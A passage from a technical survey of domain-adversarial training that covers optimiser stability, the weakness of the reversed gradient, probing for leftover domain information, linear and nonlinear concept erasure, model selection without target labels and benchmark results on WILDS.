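*Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats DANN as a three-player game between the encoder, the task head and the discriminator. It defines a solution as a *local Nash equilibrium*, a set of weights at which no network can lower its own loss by slightly changing only its own weights. Gradient descent follows the curved path towards such a point in straight steps, and each step overshoots the curve a little.

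In their numerical example, each network has one weight and the encoder and discriminator are strongly coupled, with s = 3 and r ≈ 99. Gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, but its own formula gives the smaller number.)

They replace gradient descent with *Runge–Kutta* methods, which engineers use to solve differential equations. The second-order version computes the gradients at the current weights and again after a trial step, then moves by their average. In their analysis, which ignores the smaller error terms, this removes the limit on the step size. But an exact calculation for the same example gives a limit of about 0.0067, eleven times the limit for gradient descent. On the game xy, the method still drifts outwards, but only by about 1% in 1,000 steps at μ = 0.1.

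The table compares the target accuracy of the second-order method and the baseline optimiser. In the first three rows, the baseline is gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. The VisDA dataset has 12 object classes, with computer-rendered images as the source and photographs as the target.

| Task | Adaptation method | Baseline | Runge–Kutta |
|---|---|---|---|
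| MNIST → USPS | DANN | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| VisDA | DANN | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| VisDA | *f*-divergence method | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| Amazon reviews, 12 pairs | DANN | 76.3% | 78.1% |

With the *f*-divergence method, which Acuna and colleagues had published a year earlier, accuracy peaked after 10,500 updates instead of 29,500. Each Runge–Kutta update takes 1.9 times as long, so this saves about a third of the training time.

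The gains on reviews are less convincing. The baseline figure comes from another paper, and Acuna and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by ten for their own runs. An ordinary DANN had already scored higher than both the baseline and the new result in tests by Shen and colleagues. In the digit experiments, Acuna and colleagues also chose each optimiser's settings by target accuracy, which requires target labels.

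Extrapolation, which solves the toy game xy, did worst on the digits, scoring 86.7% compared with 90.0% for plain gradient descent. It diverged at learning rates above 0.006, so it could only train slowly. Solving the toy game is therefore not enough to recommend an optimiser for DANN.

### The reversed gradient is weakest where the domain is most obvious

Even a perfect solver follows the gradients it receives, and the reversed gradient has a weakness of its own. Let p = σ(z) be the probability that a sigmoid discriminator gives to an example's true domain, where z is its score in favour of that domain. As in the earlier update by hand, the derivative of its loss, −ln p, with respect to z is −(1 − p), so the gradient that reaches the encoder after reversal is

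λ(1 − p) ∂z/∂f

where f is the feature vector. If the discriminator is linear, ∂z/∂f has the same size for every example, so only the factor 1 − p differs. A kitchen review that the discriminator recognises with p = 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, while one at p = 0.5 gets 0.5. The features that reveal the domain most clearly therefore receive a correction fifty times smaller than those that don't reveal it at all.

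A confident discriminator often has larger weights, which increase ∂z/∂f, but this doesn't make up for the shrinking factor 1 − p for long. If all the weights of a linear discriminator without a bias term double, z and ∂z/∂f double too. A p of 0.99 then rises to 0.9999, so 1 − p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the gradient becomes fifty times smaller.

With *flipped labels*, which ADDA uses, the encoder minimises −ln(1 − p) instead. The factor becomes p, so the example at p = 0.99 has a factor of 0.99. A third option is the *domain confusion* loss, which trains the encoder to bring the discriminator's output to 50%. Its factor is p − ½. In the table, a positive number pushes an example towards the other domain and a negative number pushes it back.

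| Probability of true domain, p | Reversed gradient | Flipped labels | Domain confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The reversed gradient is largest on examples the discriminator already misclassifies, and it moves them further into the other domain. Training the encoder with flipped domain labels corrects this imbalance but can make training oscillate. Tzeng and colleagues point out that when both domains' features are changing, the discriminator can respond to a successful encoder by reversing its predictions. ADDA avoids this by freezing the source encoder. The domain confusion loss has zero gradient when the discriminator assigns each domain a probability of 0.5, so it doesn't drive the two domains past each other.

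Larger gradients don't always give better results. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared gradient reversal with a domain confusion loss for training agents, and found that reversal was generally more effective across tasks. Reversal was also faster, because the confusion loss needed separate backward passes for the discriminator and the encoder.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) found the opposite in language models. Easley and Farquhar wanted to erase the information in a model's internal representations that distinguishes material it should forget from material it should retain. Gradient reversal worked less well than alternating between training a classifier and training the main network against it. They suggest that the factor 1 − p may be the cause. The classifier should make small corrections to examples it already recognises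 easily, but the main network most needs to change those same examples. A reversal layer sends both of them gradients of the same relative size.

This explanation fits the formula, but their evidence for it is limited. They give no figures for the comparison, and training in phases also changes how well trained the classifier is when the main network learns from it, which could explain the advantage instead.

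### Limiting the size of the encoder's steps

The simplest stabilisers keep the objective unchanged and control how far the encoder moves. Raising λ gradually from zero limits the effect of an untrained discriminator on the encoder. But λ scales every example's gradient equally, so the schedule can't correct the fifty-fold imbalance between the gradients of examples at p = 0.99 and p = 0.5.

*Gradient clipping* sets a maximum size for the gradient. It limits the large reversed gradients in the bottom rows of the table, which can occur when the discriminator badly misjudges an unusual example. Jung and Kim (2020) used it in a speech synthesiser in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*. They trained a classifier to identify, from the encoded text of a sentence, which of 1,151 speakers had read it, and used a reversal layer to train the text encoder to prevent this. They clipped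 gradients larger than 0.1 because earlier work had found that outliers could destabilise the encoder.

Listeners' average rating for naturalness rose from 2.17 without adversarial training to 3.04 with it, and their rating for similarity to the intended speaker rose from 2.38 to 3.33. Only six people took part. Jung and Kim didn't test adversarial training without clipping, so the benefit of clipping is unknown. Clipping doesn't help when gradients are too small.

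### Replacing the discriminator with a critic

The Wasserstein method of Shen and colleagues addresses small gradients directly. Its critic gives each feature vector a number instead of a probability. Training raises the critic's average output on the source and lowers it on the target, and the difference between the averages estimates the Wasserstein distance. This is valid only if the critic's output never changes faster than its input, so they add a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1:

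(‖∇c(h)‖ − 1)²

Here c is the critic and h is a feature vector. The penalty applies at the source features, the target features and random points on the lines between them. An earlier technique for GANs limited the critic's weights to a fixed range, but this wasted much of the network's capacity and could itself make gradients vanish or explode.

If the slope is 1 everywhere, every example pushes the encoder equally hard, however obvious its domain. Training the critic longer then gives the encoder a better estimate of the distance, without making the reversed gradient vanish as it does when a sigmoid discriminator is nearly perfect. Shen and colleagues therefore update the critic several times before each update of the encoder and task head. This makes training slower, and the engineer has to choose the number of critic updates and the penalty weight as well as λ.

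### Smoothing only the task loss

Two sets of weights can have the same task loss but differ in how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly. This sensitivity should matter more in a DANN than in ordinary training, because the discriminator's gradient keeps moving the encoder. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) measured it in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training* as the largest curvature of the task loss in any direction. When this curvature grew during training, target accuracy became unstable and fell.

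Their method looks for flatter regions with a technique called *sharpness-aware minimisation*:

1. Compute the gradient of the task loss at the current weights.
2. Move a small distance ρ uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a step against the second gradient.

They apply this to the task loss but not to the domain loss, because smoothing the domain loss lowered accuracy. In an experiment on transfer from art to clip art in Office-Home, with CDAN as the base method, accuracy was 54.3% without smoothing, 55.7% with only the task loss smoothed, 51.0% with only the domain loss smoothed, and 54.9% with both smoothed. The smoothed discriminator was worse at distinguishing the domains, so it gave the encoder a poorer estimate of the difference to remove.

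Smoothing the task loss raised CDAN's average accuracy over all twelve Office-Home pairs from 68.4% to 69.5% with ResNet-50, and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. Transformers tend to converge to sharper regions of the loss, which may explain the larger gain, as Rangwani and colleagues note. On four of the pairs, DANN gained about one point with ResNet-50 and 3.3 points with the transformer. The best ρ ranged from 0.005 to 0.05 between datasets, and Rangwani and colleagues have no automatic way to choose it.

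They also found that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to sharper regions and higher target error than plain stochastic gradient descent. Acuna and colleagues independently found that Adam was the least stable optimiser in their digit experiments, where it diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Adam is a common default in deep learning, so an engineer who adds a reversal layer to existing code may have to change the optimiser too.

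### Doing without a separate discriminator

*Discriminator-free* methods obtain the adversarial signal from the task head. *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) tested one called DALN, which other researchers had developed for images. DALN puts the predictions for a batch in a matrix, with one row per example and one column per class. It then computes the matrix's *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when each prediction is confident and the predictions across the batch are spread over the classes.

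For two reviews and two labels, the norm is 2 if the task head is certain that one review is positive and the other negative, 1.41 if it is certain that both are positive, and 1 if it gives each label 50% for both reviews. DALN's domain loss is the source norm minus the target norm, divided by the batch size. The task head is trained to increase this difference, and the encoder is trained to reduce it through a gradient reversal layer. The method is still adversarial, but it has one fewer network to balance.

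Kaloga and Kodrasi kept large pretrained speech encoders frozen and trained a small network on top of them, either to recognise emotions in seven datasets in English, French, Italian and German or to detect Parkinson's disease in Spanish speech. The table shows the average change in accuracy from source-only training, in percentage points. Accuracy for emotions is the share of each emotion's recordings recognised correctly, averaged over the emotions, and for Parkinson's it is the share of speakers classified correctly.

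| Domain shift | DANN | CDAN | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, between English datasets (6 pairs) | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Emotions, between languages (12 pairs) | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Emotions, added background noise (7 datasets) | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Parkinson's, added background noise | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

In transfer between languages, DANN did worse than source-only training on ten of the twelve pairs, and it lost 25.6 points from a French dataset to a German one. DALN gained 13.2 points on that pair but did worse than source-only training on four others. DALN's lead over DANN was statistically significant in three of the four settings, and its lead over CDAN was significant in two.

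Kaloga and Kodrasi chose all settings without target labels, which makes the comparison more realistic than most. But they report only final scores, so it isn't clear whether DANN lost accuracy because its training was unstable or because it matched the wrong emotions.

DALN can also match the wrong classes, since confident and varied predictions may still be wrong. It also favours balanced predictions. In a batch of ten reviews, fully confident predictions of five positives and five negatives have a nuclear norm of 4.47, while nine positives and one negative have a nuclear norm of 4. If 90% of the target reviews really are positive, the encoder can lower its domain loss by making some correct predictions wrong.

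### Balancing λ against the discriminator's capacity

Training against a discriminator that is too weak removes very little domain information from the features, and a larger λ can't make up for this. Suppose the source features are −1 and 1 and the target features are −3 and 3, in equal numbers. The best linear discriminator outputs 50% for all four values, so its slope is zero, and the gradient it passes to the features is zero whatever the value of λ. A discriminator with a hidden layer could learn that large values of either sign come from the target.

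With a strong discriminator, a large λ can destroy features that the task needs. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and the encoder's features allow perfect predictions but also reveal the domain perfectly. The task loss and the domain loss are both 0, so DANN's objective, L_y − λL_d, is also 0. If the encoder instead gave every input the same features, the task loss would be ln 2 (0.69) and the domain loss 2 ln 2 (1.39). The objective would then be 0.69 − 1.39λ, which is negative for any λ above 0.5, so these useless features would score better than the ones that allow perfect predictions.

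With a weaker discriminator, whose domain loss on the original features was already 1.2, the encoder could raise that loss by only 0.19, so useless features would score better only if λ were above about 3.7. A value such as λ = 1 may therefore be harmless with one discriminator and destructive with another, so an engineer who enlarges the discriminator should retune λ. The threshold also depends on the number of classes. With 31 equally common classes, guessing gives a task loss of ln 31, or 3.43, so the threshold rises to about 2.5 even against the perfect discriminator.

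Features that hide the domain and keep the task information score better than features that do only one of these, and training may find them if they exist, but sometimes they don't. Jung and Kim describe an earlier multilingual speech synthesiser that had only one training speaker for each language. Each speech sound in the training data came from a single person, so the encoder could not hide the speaker without losing information about pronunciation. Adversarial training made the synthetic voices more similar to the intended speakers but less natural. In Jung and Kim's own English data, many people pronounced each sound, and adversarial training improved the ratings for both similarity and naturalness.

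## Does a fooled discriminator mean the domain information is gone?

Features can still reveal the domain after a discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using encoders trained to hide an author's race, gender or age instead of a domain. They used the same kind of discriminator and gradient reversal layer as a DANN.

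### The leakage experiment

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet one word at a time and outputs a vector. The task head predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg removed the emojis or usernames that gave the answer away, trained on at least 160,000 tweets, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The race labels were themselves predicted from the author's location and choice of words.

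After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, or *probe*, to predict the hidden attribute from the features. The probe had the same architecture as the discriminator and used the same training and test tweets.

| Task and hidden attribute | Probe, no adversarial training | Discriminator's distance from 50% | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% |
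| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% |

Adversarial training did remove some information. On the sentiment task, the probe's advantage over guessing fell from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender it fell only from 10.1 to 8.5, although the discriminator's accuracy was within half a point of guessing. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is about half a point, so these advantages are too large to be sampling noise.

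Elazar and Goldberg checked whether overfitting could explain this result, with the encoder hiding the attribute in the training tweets but not in new ones. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was still recoverable from the tweets used in adversarial training.

Stronger discriminators helped only a little, and no setting that Elazar and Goldberg tried removed the information completely. They tested hidden layers of up to 8,000 units instead of 300, reversal weights of up to 5, and several discriminators at once. Five discriminators reduced the probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the task head could not learn.

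Rare words may be part of the reason. Tweets that probes classified correctly in at least nine of ten runs contained rarer words than tweets they classified correctly in half the runs. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words receive too few updates during training to lose their association with one group. In product reviews, brand names and novelists' names could cause the same problem.

In a follow-up study, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of this result. They tested the gender and age probes on authors who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still above chance. On tweets, blogs and hotel reviews from other collections, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 52.6%, except for age on blogs, where it was 55.1%. The probes had apparently learned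 patterns specific to one collection of tweets. They did not retest race, where the leakage was largest.

Their objection matters less for domains. If a pattern separates a collection of book reviews from a collection of kitchen reviews and also appears in held-out reviews from both, it is a real difference between the two domains.

### Why a discriminator can be at chance

A discriminator may be fooled because it can represent only a limited set of functions. The linear discriminator in the previous section, for example, could not separate features of −1 and 1 from features of −3 and 3. This can't explain the gap in the leakage experiment, because the probe had the same architecture as the discriminator. But the probe trained on fixed features, while the discriminator trained on features that kept changing.

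A discriminator can lag behind a changing encoder. Suppose it identifies kitchen reviews by one feature and gives a second feature zero weight. If the encoder moves the difference between the domains from the first feature to the second, the discriminator's accuracy drops to 50%, but a newly trained probe would classify every review correctly. By the time the discriminator learns to use the second feature, the encoder may have moved the difference again. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving the discriminator a head start and restarting it at intervals, but neither worked better than the other changes they tried. A head start may help little once the encoder starts changing.

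Training may also not have converged. In the game *xy* from the previous section, let *x* be the gap between the two domains' features and *y* the discriminator's weight. Training circles the solution at (0, 0). Whenever *y* passes through zero, the discriminator gives every review a 50% probability, even though the gap *x* is at its largest. If training stopped there, the discriminator would be completely fooled, but the features would still clearly reveal the domain.

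If the discriminator's average training loss is above 0.69, it is doing worse than it would by always answering 50%, so its errors may not mean the domain information is gone. A loss of exactly 0.69 is ambiguous, because the domains may be hidden or the discriminator may have fallen behind the model it is trained against.

### How to test a frozen encoder

Elazar and Goldberg conclude that a separately trained classifier has to check the discriminator's result, preferably on unseen data. For a DANN, the test would go as follows:

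1. Freeze the encoder and compute features for equal numbers of reviews from each domain.
2. Split the reviews into training and test sets, keeping all reviews of the same product or by the same author together.
3. Train new probes from scratch, starting with a linear one and then adding hidden layers and units until test accuracy stops rising.
4. Compare the best test accuracy with 50%, and with the accuracy of the same probes on features from source-only training.

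A probe's accuracy gives a lower limit on how much domain information can be recovered from the features. If a probe scores 80%, domain information remains, but a score of 50% may only mean that it was the wrong kind of probe.

Tests of this kind have found leftover domain information in DANN features too. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They trained classifiers to tell apart two domains' images of the same kind of object, such as photographs and sketches of clocks. With features from a DANN, the classifiers were wrong on only 13.6% of images, compared with 50% for guessing.

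Comparing images of the same class matters because the class alone can reveal the domain. If 50% of book reviews and 90% of kitchen reviews are positive, guessing "kitchen" for every positive review and "book" for every negative one is right 70% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this inference "imputation" and separates it from what the features reveal about the domain among examples with the same label. Separating the two requires labels from both domains.

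### Erasing the domain by projection

Linear erasure removes an attribute from existing features without an adversarial game. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction that the classifier uses. If the classifier's weight vector is w, scaled to length 1, each feature vector x becomes

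x − (w · x) w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then w · x = 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is zero, so the classifier's score no longer depends on the review. Another linear classifier may still predict the attribute from a different direction, so INLP trains a new one on the projected features and repeats the process until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

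Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. At first, a linear classifier distinguished words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so an engineer who used only that classifier would have missed the remaining information.

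Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated projections with a single formula. For two domains, let a be the average book feature vector minus the average kitchen one, x̄ the average over all reviews, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. If Σ is invertible, LEACE maps x to

x − a · [aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄)] / [aᵀΣ⁻¹a]

This moves every review along the direction a. With equal numbers of reviews from each domain, the fraction averages ½ for book reviews and −½ for kitchen reviews, so both domains' averages move to x̄. Of all the linear maps (with a constant term allowed) that do this, LEACE changes the features least in mean squared distance.

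The guarantee is that no linear predictor of the domain can have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, including the log loss. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss within a domain is at least the loss of its average prediction there. A linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the average features, which are now the same in both domains, so a constant prediction equal to that average does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the guarantee holds only if the average features are equal.

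Domain information can remain despite the guarantee, as in the earlier example with features of −1 and 1 for one domain and −3 and 3 for the other. Both domains average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with the log loss) gives every example a 50% probability. But the linear rule "target if the feature is above 2" is right 75% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. A nonlinear rule, "target if the feature is above 2 or below −2", is always right.

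The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the formula, as He and colleagues point out. The averages of new reviews will differ slightly.

Linear erasure can reduce a model's performance slightly or severely, depending on how much the task depends on the erased attribute. On short biographies represented by BERT features, LEACE prevented logistic regression from predicting gender and lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. INLP had lowered it from 80.9% to 75.2% in a similar experiment. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

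### Recent tests on language models

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to erase an actual domain label, the source or language of a document. Given a summary of a Swiss court case in one language, they used language-model features to search for the summary of the same case in another. For German and French, one multilingual model ranked the right summary first 18% of the time before erasure and 75% afterwards. Erasers fitted to one collection also did not reduce performance on unrelated search tasks.

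Fan and colleagues note that an earlier study of multilingual search had mixed results with LEACE. In their tests, erasure did not help when the articles came from dozens of sources with only a few articles each. Their large gains came from a task in which every feature affects the similarity between documents. A classifier can give an irrelevant feature little weight, so it may gain less from erasure.

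Erasing nonlinear information is harder. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that nonlinear classifiers can still partly recover attributes after earlier erasure methods have been applied, including one that fine-tunes a language model against a discriminator. Kernel versions of linear erasure map the features into a new space and erase the attribute linearly there, so a classifier that is nonlinear in that space can still recover it.

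Their own method trains a series of encoders to reduce a kernel measure of dependence, which is zero only when the features and the attribute are independent. It preserved more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, and the loss of accuracy was smaller with features from more capable language models. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead matches the groups' feature distributions after a projection. Nonlinear probes fell close to chance in some settings, and the attribute became harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions.

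*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions for complete nonlinear erasure. The method trains an encoder to produce features that are independent of the attribute, and a decoder to reconstruct the original input from those features and the attribute. If both independence and reconstruction are perfect, no probe can recover the attribute, and the features keep all the other information in the input. In tests on erasing gender from BERT features, the resulting features predicted professions more accurately than those from Akbari and colleagues' method at the same level of erasure.

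Simai and colleagues do not guarantee that training reaches these ideal conditions. They also assume that the attribute is independent of all other information in the input. If the attribute is the domain, this would require the share of positive reviews to be the same for books as for kitchen products.

### What leftover information means for transfer

Leftover domain information weakens the theoretical case for a DANN. If a probe identifies the domain with 56% accuracy, the divergence term in the error bound is at least about 0.12 for task heads as flexible as the probe, even if the discriminator's accuracy suggested it was zero. This loosens the guarantee on target error, but the error itself may still be low.

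Shen, Jones and colleagues compared DANN with contrastive pretraining on unlabelled images from both domains. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the network on source labels, with no penalty for revealing the domain. Living-17 is another image benchmark, derived from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Method | Domain classifier's error | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | DANN | 13.6% | 45.8% |
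| DomainNet | Contrastive pretraining | 7.5% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | DANN | 18.0% | 71.3% |
| Living-17 | Contrastive pretraining | 12.7% | 75.1% |

Contrastive features made the domains easier to tell apart on both datasets, but target accuracy was only slightly lower on one and higher on the other. Both methods clearly improved on source-only training with the same image alterations, which reached 37.7% on DomainNet and 63.3% on Living-17.

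A task head can work in both domains even when the features still reveal the domain. Suppose one feature is 1 for sketches and −1 for photographs, and another is 1 for clocks and −1 for butterflies. A probe can identify the domain perfectly. But the domain feature is constant across sketches, so a task head trained on them learns to rely on the class feature, which also works for photographs. In the contrastive features, Shen, Jones and colleagues found that the directions that predict the class were nearly perpendicular to those that predict the domain. Leftover domain information is more harmful when the task head uses it, and a domain probe can't show whether it does.

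Perfect invariance forces errors when class proportions differ, as an earlier section explained, and linear erasure has a similar problem. Suppose positive reviews have average features p in both domains, and negative reviews have average features n. If 50% of reviews are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the domain averages are 0.5p + 0.5n and 0.9p + 0.1n. Linear erasure must make these averages equal, which requires p = n, and then no linear predictor of sentiment can achieve a lower log loss than a constant one. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the task label and the attribute are associated, linear erasure over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear task signal or leave the attribute linearly detectable among examples with the same label.

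They observed this conflict in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, and linear classifiers became worse at the diagnosis. Equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis recovered most of that loss. Doing the same for reviews would require sentiment labels for the kitchen reviews.

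## Does the method beat ordinary training in fair comparisons and on unseen domains?

DANN beat source-only training on most of the image tasks described so far, but in many of those comparisons researchers used labels from the target domain to choose the reversal weight, the learning rate or when to stop training. Those labels aren't available in unsupervised adaptation. When researchers compared the methods on equal terms and chose settings more realistically, DANN's advantage shrank, and on some tasks DANN did much worse than source-only training.

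### Choosing settings without target labels

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences. Thirty-five had official code, and the code for 33 of those used target labels to choose between models. In six of the papers, the stated method was reverse validation or one of two others designed to work without target labels, but the code for five of these six used the labels.

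Using target labels to choose settings and when to stop training inflates the published gains, because target accuracy varies a lot between settings and during training. Someone who can see the target accuracy reports the peak, which an engineer without target labels would reach only by luck. DANN probably benefits more from this than source-only training does, since it has more settings to choose from.

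Weak baselines inflate the gains too. Few researchers retrain the older methods they compare with their own, so Musgrave and colleagues retrained them, trying 100 random settings for every method on every pair of domains. The table gives average accuracies when they used target labels to choose the settings.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (6 pairs) | 81.3% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
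| Office-Home (12 pairs) | 62.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.7% | 93.8% | 95.9% |

DANN still beat source-only training on average, but by only 3.1 points on Office-Home. In the figures Acuna and colleagues listed for the same dataset, the gain was 11.5 points, mainly because source-only training scored just 46.1%. Newer methods' lead over DANN also shrank. In papers from 2021, it averaged 20.3 points on the Office-Home pair where it was largest, but the largest lead in the new experiments was 7.9 points.

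Musgrave and colleagues then tested scores that require no target labels. One of them, *information maximisation*, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For two reviews, it is 0.69 if the network is certain that one is positive and the other negative. It is 0 if the network is certain that both are positive, or if it gives each label a probability of 50% for both. *Deep embedded validation* measures the loss on source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble target examples. *Soft neighbourhood density* is high when each target feature vector has many close neighbours.

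Each score was used to choose among all methods and settings on eleven pairs of domains, after networks with poor source accuracy were discarded. Networks chosen by information maximisation averaged 68.7% target accuracy, and those chosen by deep embedded validation averaged 67.5%. Choosing with target labels gave about 82.5%. Source-only training reached 71.5% on the same pairs, although on separate target images, so adapting and then choosing with either score was probably worse than not adapting. Networks chosen by soft neighbourhood density did no better than guessing, because an encoder that maps every image to the same point gets an excellent score.

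The results were better when the engineer had already settled on DANN and needed only to choose its settings. Choosing them by deep embedded validation lost an average of 5.5 points compared with choosing by target labels, and information maximisation lost 9.3. When target labels were used, DANN beat source-only training by 7.7 points on these eleven pairs. An engineer might therefore keep a gain of about two points with deep embedded validation, or end up slightly behind source-only training with information maximisation. The losses varied widely between pairs. Musgrave and colleagues did not test reverse validation, which Ganin and colleagues had used for their review classifiers.

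Labelling a few target examples would give a more reliable score, but Musgrave and colleagues point out that it would then be better to train on them. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) addresses it for medical images.

### Tests on shifts from real applications

Most of these image tasks involve changes of style, such as photographs and clip art. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets and ran DANN on six. They left out wheat detection, because DANN doesn't adapt easily to locating objects, and a set of online comments whose labelled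 and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution.

Each method was tried with ten random settings, and the best setting was chosen using labelled data from separate validation domains, such as another hospital. This avoids using target labels but requires labels from a domain outside the training set. Methods that used unlabelled data received about twice as much computation as source-only training.

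| Task and shift | Measure | Source-only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Land use from satellites, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Tumours in tissue, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 |
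| Star ratings of reviews, new reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 53.3% |

DANN did not beat source-only training on any of the six datasets. The differences on animals, land use and reviews are too small to matter. On reviews, the only text dataset, the difference is less than one review out of the 75 for each reviewer. Adaptation had little room to improve the reviews score, since adding the true ratings of the unlabelled reviews raised it only to 56.4%.

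The other three losses are large. Results on tumours varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for source-only training and 9.2 for DANN, but the unlabelled images were clearly useful. A network pretrained on them with contrastive learning and then trained on the labelled images reached 91.4%.

To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues also tested DANN on transfer from photographs to sketches in DomainNet, where it raised accuracy from 35.9% to 39.4%. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the losses on WILDS. But they used target labels to choose the DomainNet settings, so the two experiments differ in how settings were chosen as well as in their data.

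WILDS is a limited test of the method. The unlabelled animal photos came from additional cameras rather than the test cameras, so DANN was matching the training data to the wrong target. Sagawa and colleagues also treated all labelled domains as a single source, and they note that methods that use the separate domains, or newer ways of matching features, might do better.

### Training on several sources for an unseen domain

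In domain generalisation, no target data is available for training, but DANN can still train on several labelled sources, such as reviews of books, DVDs and electronics. The discriminator then predicts which source each review came from. If the three sources are equally common, a discriminator that gives each one a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The reversed gradient trains the encoder to push the loss towards that value, in the hope that features that don't distinguish these three product types won't distinguish a fourth either.

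Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, instead give each source its own discriminator to separate it from all the others. Ten sources then need ten discriminators, rather than the 45 needed to compare every pair. They found that the gradient reversal layer made training very sensitive to its settings, so they alternated the updates.

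The earlier error bound doesn't directly justify this procedure, because it contains the divergence between source and target, while the multi-source DANN reduces the divergences among the sources. Albuquerque and colleagues connect the two through mixtures of the sources, such as 50% books, 30% DVDs and 20% electronics. If no two sources have a divergence above ε, no two mixtures do either. For example, if "gripping" appears in 20% of book reviews, 12% of DVD reviews and 4% of electronics reviews, its share in any mixture is between 4% and 20%, so two mixtures can differ by at most 16 percentage points, the gap between books and electronics.

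Let M be the mixture closest to the unseen domain T, and let γ be the divergence between M and T. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, give the resulting bound in this form:

e_T(h) ≤ Σ αᵢ eᵢ(h) + ½γ + ½ε + η̄

Here eᵢ(h) is the error on source i, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and η̄ is the weighted average of the ideal joint errors between each source and the unseen domain. The proof has three steps.

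1. Apply the original two-domain bound to each source and take the weighted average. The result contains ½ d(i, T), half the divergence between source i and the unseen domain.
2. By the triangle inequality, d(i, T) ≤ d(i, M) + d(M, T).
3. The second of these divergences is γ. The first is at most ε, because a single source also counts as a mixture.

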